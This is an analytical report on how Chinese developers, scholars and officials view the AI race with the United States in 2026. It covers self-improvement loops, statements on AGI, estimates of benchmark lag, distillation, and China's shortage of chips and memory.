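American AI companies mostly expect recursive self-improvement to happen through software, with AI writing the code and running the experiments that produce its successor. Qian reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei described such a cycle in January 2026, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman hopes to have AI building its own successor by 2028. Because the cycle runs inside data centres, it could speed up sharply. Many American fears about coming second are based on this "intelligence explosion".

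Zhang Peng's loop would be much slower, because a robot has to pick up a real cup in real time, and somebody has to build, power and repair the robot. The loop would probably take years to produce large gains. It would also suit China, which has more factories than the United States and fewer advanced chips.

Qian suspects that the idea is popular in China partly because Chinese companies cannot buy enough chips, which gives them good reason to like a theory in which chips don't decide the outcome. American companies have the opposite incentive, Qian points out, since they have the chips and much less manufacturing. Because of these incentives, neither side's enthusiasm is strong evidence about which loop will work.

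Chinese laboratories also resemble American ones more in their work than in their scientists' statements. In February 2026 the developer MiniMax announced that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that it was using records of its AI's tool use for further training and that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian notes that neither organization described this as recursive self-improvement.

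Both achievements show that Chinese laboratories are working on a software loop even while prominent Chinese scientists talk about robots. But they are easy to overrate, because writing most of a company's code is different from deciding which research is worth doing, and a hundred new designs matter only if some of them beat the existing ones.

### What Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent say about superintelligence

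The boldest Chinese statement on superintelligence came from Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive. On 24 September 2025 he told the company's annual technology conference that AGI now appeared inevitable and would be only a beginning. He described three stages:

- AI learns from humans by training on the text they have written.
- AI assists humans by using tools, writing code and acting in the world.
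- AI surpasses humans by improving itself.

Wu said the last stage requires two breakthroughs. First, AI needs direct access to raw data about the physical world instead of the second-hand summaries it often gets today. A carmaker, for instance, plans next year's model from customer surveys and meetings, while a superintelligent AI with all the data could design a far better car. Second, AI must learn to rebuild its own training systems and upgrade its own design, so that millions of small adjustments add up to a system that evolves by itself. Wu's loop combines the American idea of AI that rewrites its own software with the Chinese idea that AI needs to learn from the physical world.

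Afra Wang writes in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* that the speech was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Wu also had a commercial interest in the idea, since Alibaba rents out computing power, and he used the speech to promote the company's plan to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. ChinaTalk's introduction to the article says Wu seemed sincere, but the jump in Alibaba's share price probably explains more.

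Wu also used "AGI" loosely. About six weeks after calling AGI inevitable, he told a conference in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025 that it was no longer just a concept but a present reality (zhangxinyue 2025, *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*). Other Chinese developers also set a modest standard for AGI. In July 2026 Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

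Tang was more cautious than Wu when he spoke in January 2026. He said that computers can store more than people, run more complex logic and search faster, and that a machine that combined all three might become superintelligent "in certain areas". He was confident that a major new method would appear during 2026, and named continual learning as one candidate. He hoped Zhipu would find the method but said it might not.

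At the same meeting Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued that self-training had already begun. He said that Anthropic's model Claude had written 95% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and that Cursor, another coding tool, was retraining its models every few hours on user data. But Yao saw this as "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap". Each example was confined to a narrow setting, and he thought people had not yet worked out what proof of a self-learning AI would look like. It might be a trading system that makes a lot of money, or an answer to a scientific question that people had been unable to solve.

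Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, went further. He said that progress feels explosive to users but is linear for the people building the models, and that even ChatGPT was part of that steady growth. Less than four months earlier, Alibaba's chief executive had promised "exponential technological leaps". But Lin and Yao were describing what they had seen up to January 2026, and steady progress until then does not rule out a later acceleration.

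### When does a small lag matter?

Suppose China stays six months behind the United States, roughly in line with Chan's estimate of "several months or more". If progress continues at a steady pace, the gap in ability will always equal six months of progress at today's pace. But if AI doubles the speed of research every six months, the gap will grow to 12 months of progress at today's pace and then to 24, even though China is still six months behind on the calendar.

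The dominance doctrine predicts this growing lead. But a follower can shorten its delay by reading published research, hiring experienced people or training on the leader's outputs. Slow steps such as building factories and testing robots would also limit how far the leader could pull away.

Few prominent Chinese speakers say in public that a small lead in AGI would settle the competition. Wu comes closest to describing the acceleration that would make a small lead decisive, but he did not present it as a contest between countries. *Qiushi* has carried a warning about an intelligence explosion. The *People's Daily* contributors who called AI a "winner takes all" field were worried about customers getting locked in to one country's products, which could happen without AI improving itself.

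Many of China's policy advisers doubt that AGI is close. Most of the influential ones see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, according to an article in The Wire China, a business magazine. According to another article in the magazine, written after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Beijing's focus on the economy does not mean that Chinese laboratories neglect the frontier. Both articles can be right, since the advisers do not train the models.

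Some senior figures think China should compete over something other than AGI. Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked institute for AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone matters more for China than chasing AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, puts practical problems first. Wang Jian, a member of China's top political advisory body, said in March 2026 that the important question was which country's AI could contribute more to the world, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026).

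Xi has not said publicly how much a lead in AGI would matter. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, infers from his July 2026 speech in Shanghai that Beijing does not regard a lead of a few months as decisive, because he put openness and shared benefits at the centre of China's approach. That is plausible, but Xi was speaking to foreign guests and wanted them to use Chinese AI.

Several of the technologists expect China to catch up even if Americans reach AGI first. Yao argued at AGI-Next that once somebody has shown that a method works, Chinese teams copy it quickly and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, made the same argument by pointing to the internet, which began in the United States before China built world-leading applications such as WeChat.

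These precedents are reassuring only if AI behaves like earlier technologies. An electric car does not help to design the next one, but an AI that does research might, which would give the first company to build it an automatic advantage in building a better one. When the moderator asked Yao which company was most likely to lead the next big change in method, he chose OpenAI.

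## How far behind do Chinese developers and scholars think China is?

Most Chinese developers and scholars who discussed the gap publicly in 2026 thought the best Chinese models were behind the best American ones. They disagreed about how large the gap was and whether China was closing it. Most independent tests measured a lag of three to eight months, depending on the model and the task.

### The forecasts at AGI-Next

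At the AGI-Next panel on 10 January 2026, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panelists how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031.

Lin Junyang of Alibaba called this "a dangerous question" because speakers at such events are not supposed to be discouraging, according to ChinaTalk's translation of the transcript. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20% and added that this was "already very optimistic". One reason he gave was that American companies have far more computing power and spend much of it on research into next-generation models.

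Yao thought the chance was "quite high" but gave no number. His optimism depended on better Chinese chipmaking and software, a stronger market for business AI and more researchers willing to take risks. Yang Qiang, the computer scientist from Hong Kong, expected Chinese companies to do best with consumer products and to catch up quickly in business software. Tang Jie of Zhipu, who also gave no odds, said China had to admit that it was behind in research, especially in company laboratories, but added that younger researchers were bolder than his own generation.

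Lin and Yao may disagree less than they seem to. Yao's "quite high" could mean 30% or 70%, and Lin's 20% is still a real chance that Chinese companies will overtake every American rival within five years.

Tang made the gloomiest remark of the day in his own talk, saying that the gap "might still be widening". Chinese open-weight releases had led some people to think that China's models had surpassed America's, he said, but most American models are closed. Their developers do not publish the weights, so comparisons among open models leave out the strongest competitors.

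Tang had reasons both to sound confident and to emphasize how far behind China was. Zhipu had recently sold shares to the public, but Li closed the panel by asking for more money and chips for Chinese researchers.

Outsiders can still see a widening gap when weights are closed, though, because anyone who pays for access to a closed model can test it, and several organisations do. The gap would grow unseen only if American companies had much better models that outsiders could not use at all, and Anthropic announced such a model three months after Tang spoke.

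### The reaction to Claude Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their own systems first.

Judging by the reactions in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, few Chinese commentators doubted Anthropic's description of the model, even though the company's chief executive supports export controls and some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI".

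The most pessimistic article appeared in Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs. Its author argued that everyone had grown used to AI companies selling their best models to anyone who could pay. If those companies stopped, the author wrote, companies that were behind could no longer train on those models' outputs and would struggle even to find out how the models solve problems. The author called it an illusion that Chinese companies would soon catch up.

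China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried specifically about cybersecurity. Glasswing members could use Mythos to find and fix flaws and share what they learned, while Chinese security companies had to work on their own. The analysts thought the gap might widen further in work on zero-day flaws, which attackers can exploit before the software's maker knows about them.

Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, paid more attention to the price of Mythos. Anthropic planned to charge about 67% more for it than for its previous best model, and to sell it only to customers it chose. The account thought these plans reflected real concern about safety, but also that Anthropic was testing how much it could charge.

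By June opinion was more mixed. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li Yan (2026) of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, warned that concentrating such power in a few technology companies could intensify competition between countries. Tang was more confident, telling Elon Musk on X that China would have a model equal to Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

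Tang's two statements are compatible, though they sound like a change of mind. If a Chinese company matched Mythos in December, that would be eight months after Anthropic's announcement, and Anthropic would have made further progress by then.

### A comparison by layer

Also in June, Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong and two co-authors published a paper comparing China and the United States in five layers of the AI stack. Chow, in *US AI dominance vulnerable to China amid long-term ‘structural challenges’, scholar says*, summarised their findings for the South China Morning Post:

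- The United States is far ahead in advanced chips and in AI infrastructure.
- China clearly leads in energy and in applications.
- The United States still has the best models, but the gap is narrowing to "a manageable range".

Li and his co-authors concluded that China could end American dominance across the whole stack in 10 to 20 years. Tang's forecast was six months, but only for a single model.

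Two months later, the American research firm Rhodium Group published a similar assessment. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with a group of advanced economies it calls the G7+. It agrees with Li about energy, chips and data centres but rates China higher than Li did on models, where it sees the two sides "at parity".

Goujon and colleagues disagreed with Li about applications. They judged the G7+ dominant in digital applications and services, and China dominant in connected devices. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how they defined applications. Li stressed how fast Chinese companies were building cheap AI into the wider economy, which is different from selling the world's most popular software.

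### Kimi K3 and the claim of a 3% gap

On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, placed it third in the world. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Chow's newspaper belongs to Alibaba, which had also just presented a new model.

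Moonshot's own results were more mixed. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Cai Cuihong, who studies American policy at Fudan University in Shanghai, noted that Moonshot's technical report acknowledged that K3 still trailed the best closed American models.

Speaking in August to the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai agreed that the gap between models was narrowing but named three areas in which China still faces challenges: core technologies and the resources for innovation, the capacity to turn AI into products and industries, and building an international ecosystem.

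This idea of being behind is broader than a lag in months, because a Chinese model could equal Claude on every test and still earn little abroad if foreign companies did not want to build on it. Cai also partly disagrees with Li Cheng, who counts applications among China's strengths.

K3 soon fell from near the top, and by mid-September it was in ninth place, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

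*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily on 9 October, nevertheless put the performance gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, an American research service, which had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. The newspaper also quoted Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. He said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models.

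Later that month, the Chinese technology commentator She Zongming (2026) described the same period very differently in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, writing that there had been so little news of Chinese models for two months that people were asking whether they were finished. Top-ten lists consisted almost entirely of American models. Since late July, Chinese companies had released no flagships, only "Flash" models, which are fast and cheap. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, whose release in September preceded the 3% figure, is one of these. She Zongming had celebrated K3 in July and now feared having spoken too soon.

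Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the leading models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). Either the leading models had improved in those six weeks, or Artificial Analysis had changed its scoring method.

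These rankings change so fast that it is risky to quote a Chinese speaker without giving the date. Someone who called the gap tiny in late July and someone who called it large in early October could both have been relying on the same league table.

### What independent tests show

Several organisations outside China estimate how far in time today's best Chinese models trail American ones, or today's best open-weight models trail closed ones. They do not all measure the same thing.

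Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which accounts for each test's difficulty. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, uses a similar method for tests in five fields, including tests that developers cannot see in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks at cyberattacks, and Clark (2026) reports its July estimate in *Import AI 465*.

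The main index from Artificial Analysis gives more than half its weight to agents and short programming tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, says this makes the index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. The most recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026).

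| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, in Clark | Open-weight and closed models, July 2026, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
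| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, July 2026, general ability (ECI) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | The same models, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |

Open-weight models are not all Chinese, but the strongest ones in 2026 mostly have been.

Zhang Yaqin's estimate of two to three months is at the optimistic end. Only the Artificial Analysis index gives a shorter lag, and that was just after K3 came out. The choice of test matters a lot. For the same model in the same month, scaling01 found a lag more than three times as long on one index as on the other.

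Chinese models tend to do better on tests their developers can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI saw the same pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's own tests it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

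CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one test to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions make bias less likely, though CAISI is part of the US government and might seem to have an interest in finding China behind. Yao had made a related criticism at AGI-Next, saying that China pays too much attention to leaderboards, and he praised DeepSeek for caring less about them than others do.

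K3 was clearly weak at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In another test of 41 tasks, K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in about 20.

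Moonshot improved on this quickly. In December AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks (*AISI's Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5 (2026)*). So Tang's prediction of a Chinese Mythos by the end of the year came true, at least for this kind of task, although the model came from Moonshot, not from his own company.

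These results do not suggest that the gap between released models widened in 2026. AISI's estimate for cyberattacks had been six to ten months through most of 2025. By July it was four to seven, and in December AISI thought the gap had broadly held. But if progress is speeding up, the difference in ability can grow even when the number of months stays the same or shrinks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 about six months behind and wrote that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

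### Why 3% cannot be turned into months

A percentage gap depends heavily on the test. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a Stanford University estimate of 2.7% for the gap between the best American and Chinese models. A month later, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9%. The estimates differ because Stanford and Bloomberg used different measures, not because China fell further behind in those few weeks.

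One reason is that easy tests squeeze strong models together. CAISI treats a test like an exam and assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the difficulty of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 12 times as good. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 92% of the time, a gap of 42 percentage points. On an easy task that DeepSeek's model solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.7% of the time, so the same difference in ability produces a gap of less than three percentage points.

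The actual results looked much like this:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

CAISI judged the model to be eight months behind, but the gap on the mathematics test was 3 points, as small as the one in the October headline.

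The other reason is that converting points into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. If the best models gain three points a month on a test, a three-point gap equals one month. If they are close to the maximum and gain half a point a month, the same gap equals six months.

Even on a well-designed index, a gap in points does not convert neatly into months. The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 should equal about seven months, but Epoch measured a gap of four. Scores jump when companies release new models, so a follower may be many points behind a leader that pulled ahead only recently.

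A percentage gap also does not show how much a better model is worth to customers. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told the German broadcaster DW that for 98% of customers a difference of 1 or 2% did not justify paying 10 to 20 times as much. Yao, however, had argued at AGI-Next that many companies would pay for the best model. In Yao's example, the best model can do eight or nine of an employee's ten daily tasks and a weaker one only five or six. Because the employee does not know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, someone has to check them all.

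### Release dates and finished models

Most estimates of the lag compare release dates, but companies often finish a model well before they release it. The estimates are therefore off if one side waits longer than the other.

Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January, keeps it for three months and releases it on 1 April. A Chinese company releases an equally good model on 1 October, six months later. If the Chinese company kept its model for only one month, it finished on 1 September, which is eight months after the American company did:

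6 months between releases + 3 months' American wait − 1 month's Chinese wait = 8 months

scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before it was announced. In an online discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at less than two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April and matched a Claude model from February. Another replied that Anthropic already had Mythos by February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and so put the true gap at about six months.

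This is the strongest version of Tang's argument, because it does not depend on whether American companies publish their weights. But it is hard to check, because companies rarely say when they finished a model. In this case, only Anthropic's date for Mythos is public, and scaling01 warns that the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described. If Beijing starts holding back the best Chinese models for security reasons, release dates will instead make China look further behind than it is.

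Outsiders can also estimate when China will match the best existing American model, whether or not it is publicly available. In July scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese ECI scores and found that it would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model was announced. Zhipu's own trend line would reach that level on 31 December 2026, just within Tang's deadline. These forecasts assume that progress continues at its recent pace, and the plausible dates span many months.

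### Does distillation explain the catch-up?

Some Americans attribute China's progress to Chinese companies copying American models through distillation. A developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, and can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. ABC News reported that the US government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation". Anthropic has said several times that it traced such campaigns to Chinese laboratories.

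If Chinese companies rely on distillation, benchmark scores overstate their ability to innovate, and American companies could widen the gap by guarding their models better. A Founder Park writer assumed that companies behind the frontier distil, and expected them to suffer when they no longer can.

Anthropic's reports are good evidence that distillation happens, but not of how much it contributes. scaling01 looked for signs of it in the rate of progress and found that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, even though American companies had more chips and better models to help them. That would fit large-scale distillation, but scaling01 also offered other explanations: following is easier than leading, developers can train specifically for well-known tests, and the comparison included the two Chinese companies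 that had improved fastest.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness in cyberattacks may be another clue that it learned from American models' answers. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so K3 would have had fewer good examples to copy. Moonshot may instead have put more effort into skills its customers wanted.

Chinese engineers mostly reject the charge of theft, or at least its sweeping version. H, the engineer interviewed in *Topology of "China AI"*, considers the belief that "all Chinese innovation relies on theft" one of America's biggest misunderstandings of Chinese AI. H calls it "copeism", a way for Americans to comfort themselves, and thinks it hurts them because people who assume that Chinese teams steal do not study their methods. H also said in the interview that American products were still more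 reliable.

Moonshot gave a more technical reply. A company representative, quoted by She Zongming, said K3 improved mainly because of original work on its architecture. The changes included a new method for adjusting the model's parameters during training, a more efficient way of handling long texts, and a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. A developer cannot learn how to build any of these by copying another model's answers.

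This is a good answer to the claim that K3 is just a copy, but it does not settle whether Moonshot also used American outputs, since a company can design its own architecture and then train the model partly on Claude's answers. Mowshowitz judged K3 to be "somewhat distilled".

She Zongming adds that distillation can help a company follow its rivals but not overtake them. K3 beat every other model, including Claude Fable 5, in a contest for building attractive web pages, and tied with Fable 5 for first place on a test of making AI chips run efficiently. These are narrow areas, but a pure copy would be unlikely to beat the original in them.

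In the autumn, Anthropic and other American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and the two quiet months for Chinese models followed. Many people took the lull as proof that China had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro while those defences were in place, which She Zongming calls the most direct counterexample. The release is not conclusive, because Moonshot could have collected American models' answers before the defences went up or found ways around them. But if distillation had been the main reason for China's progress, the lag should have started to grow by the end of the year, and on AISI's cyber tests it had not.

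## Why do they see chips as the main weakness, and how would they overcome it?

Many Chinese developers blame their lag on a shortage of computing power, which they trace largely to US limits on the sale of advanced chips. Their remedies range from joining thousands of weaker chips together to building China's own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Most of these help somewhat, but none looks likely to give China as much computing power as the United States before 2030.

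### What Chinese developers say they lack

In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek became famous, its founder Liang Wenfeng told a Chinese interviewer that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. In the same interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he estimated that the best Chinese teams, which had fewer chips, needed four times as much compute as the best foreign teams to get an equal result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, he said, and learning less from the same data doubled it again.

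Liang went further at a meeting with investors in 2026, attributing "all the differences we see in talent, model capabilities, and applications" to computing power, according to minutes quoted in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, 2026). By then he also saw money as part of the problem, adding that China invests less in AI than the United States.

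DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. But ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says Liang was reportedly so furious about the leak that he paused a new funding round. His reaction suggests that the minutes are at least roughly genuine.

"All the differences" is too strong even by Liang's own account. In answers from the same meeting, published by the business newsletter The Low Down (2026), he said Chinese companies were behind in preparing high-quality training data because they had started later. He said more money or chips would not speed up this work, and he expected Chinese companies to handle the problem fairly well within a year.

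Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave the best-known estimate of the gap at the AGI-Next meeting in January 2026. He said American compute might be 10 to 100 times "ours". He added that American companies could devote much of their compute to research, while serving customers used up most of Alibaba's, according to ChinaTalk.

This second complaint may matter more than the first. Most experiments fail, so a company needs spare chips to find the few ideas that work. If customers are using nearly all the chips, researchers have to stick to ideas they expect to succeed.

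At the same meeting, Tencent's Yao Shunyu named two obstacles behind the shortage. One was production capacity, especially lithography, and the other was software.

Liang's minutes contain a rough check on Lin's range. The largest American models, he said, have about 800 billion active parameters, the ones that a model uses for each piece of text. China's best have tens of billions, roughly a tenth as many. A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train a model is:

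compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × pieces of training text

Training a model ten times larger on the same amount of text takes ten times the compute. Developers usually train larger models on more text as well, and using ten times as much text would take a hundred times the compute.

According to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*, Liang estimated that training a model on the largest scale would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips from the older H series. Huawei had allocated it 16,000 Ascend 950s, or 8% of the 200,000 it would need.

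Liang told investors that DeepSeek could not afford to train such a model even if it spent all its new funding on compute. This is a little surprising, because 50,000 Nvidia chips at about $40,000 each would cost $2 billion, and DeepSeek had just raised more than $7 billion. He may also have been counting the data centre, failed experiments and the extra cost of getting restricted chips into China.

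### Does China have more computing power than the United States?

One official estimate seems to contradict this. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, has put China's share of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity at about 39% and America's at 31%. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites the figures as evidence that China is not entirely behind in computing power. The paper does not explain how the academy measured capacity, but the academy and Lin could both be right if they were measuring different things.

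A national total can include every AI chip in the country at its maximum theoretical speed, even if the chip is old, weak or idle. It can also include chips scattered among city data centres and universities, which are hard to use together to train one large model. Lin was talking about the compute that model developers can use. He could have meant China's compute or only Alibaba's when he said "ours".

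The number of companies sharing the chips also makes a big difference. Liang complained that the United States has "maybe three" companies building foundation models, while China has far too many, so each gets a small share. Suppose each country has 100 units of compute. If three American companies share 60 of them, each has 20. If 15 Chinese companies share 30 and the other 70 are in local data centres, each company has two. Each American company would then have ten times as much compute as each Chinese one, even though the national totals are equal.

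Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. If China's 39% counts only chips located in China, it understates what Chinese companies can use.

The academy's figure is a poor guide to who can train the best models. China's own chip production, at least, is far too small to support a lead. Epoch AI (2026) estimates Huawei's and Nvidia's chip production by converting each chip's speed into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

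| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, and each is much weaker, so their total computing power is less than 4% of that of Nvidia's chips. This doesn't directly measure the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia sells worldwide, some of its chips reach Chinese companies, and both countries have other chip designers. Still, a 25-fold difference is well within Lin's range.

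### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has the most confident answer to the shortage. In June 2025 he told *People's Daily* that Huawei's individual chips were one generation behind America's, but that the company made up for this by linking chips in clusters and using "mathematics to compensate for physics." He also said there was no need to worry about chips, because stacking and clustering gave results as good as the best in the world (interview translated in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, Schneider 2025).

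Schneider points out that these statements are hard to reconcile. He also warns that Huawei and Beijing have reasons to understate the company's abilities, since Washington might relax its controls if Chinese chips seemed harmless. But Ren's remarks appeared on the front page of the Party's newspaper, where he had good reason to reassure Chinese readers.

Clustering works because developers already divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips. The chips constantly exchange results, and a chip waiting for data sits idle. Chip companies therefore build groups of chips with very fast connections. Nvidia's standard group has 72 chips, any of which can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix, introduced in 2025, connects 384 chips, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192.

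On paper, a full SuperPoD is about as powerful as 1,200 of Nvidia's B300 chips, but it takes up 160 cabinets, while the Nvidia chips would fill 17 racks.

Huawei can't give all 8,192 chips full-speed connections to one another. It puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and joins eight of those groups. Data travels quickly between neighbouring chips, but data sent between distant chips has to pass through shared links that can become congested. The software therefore has to keep most communication between nearby chips.

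Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement. They contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. If engineers spread the experts over more chips, each chip has less to store and calculate. The chips exchange many messages, but most are tiny, so the speed of each connection matters less. Many leading Chinese models use this design.

According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek considers the SuperPoD comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. Epoch AI says Huawei is most competitive in large systems, but notes that it has not published the measurements needed to judge how well distant chips communicate. Huawei scheduled the full system for the last quarter of 2026, so few outsiders have had time to test it.

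Alvin Graylin, who talked to Chinese practitioners in Shanghai in July, thinks clustering is an expensive but workable way to train models, and much less useful for making each answer cheaper (Graylin and colleagues). That is a problem for companies like Alibaba, which uses most of its compute to answer customers. Clustering also doesn't increase the number of chips, and Huawei does not make enough of them.

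### Making more chips in China

Liang thinks the main limit on Huawei is production capacity. Epoch AI agrees for now, and traces the problem to high-bandwidth memory.

Huawei built up a stockpile of foreign memory before Washington restricted it in December 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and its estimate of Huawei's output for the year shows how the company copes:

- 750,000 chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.
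- 430,000 are an older model that uses what remains of the foreign stockpile, plus memory smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Nvidia's chips are also improving faster than Huawei's. Epoch separates the two effects:

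gap in output = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per unit of memory

This is 73 × 2.7, or about 200, in 2026, and should be 11 × 9, or about 100, in 2028. China will have solved much of its memory problem by then, but weaker processors will cancel out much of the benefit. Even if Chinese memory production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, Epoch calculates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18% of what Nvidia will probably produce in 2028.

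These forecasts could be wrong because they depend on estimates of factory capacity, which neither company publishes, and because Huawei may find more ways to use ordinary memory. But Epoch finds a more than twentyfold gap in every year to 2028, even at the ends of its estimated ranges, so quite large errors would not change the conclusion.

The software also has to improve. Ren told *People's Daily* that nobody can strangle China's software, because it consists of mathematics and code, but Yao, who develops models, called software a main bottleneck. DeepSeek's experience supports Yao. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

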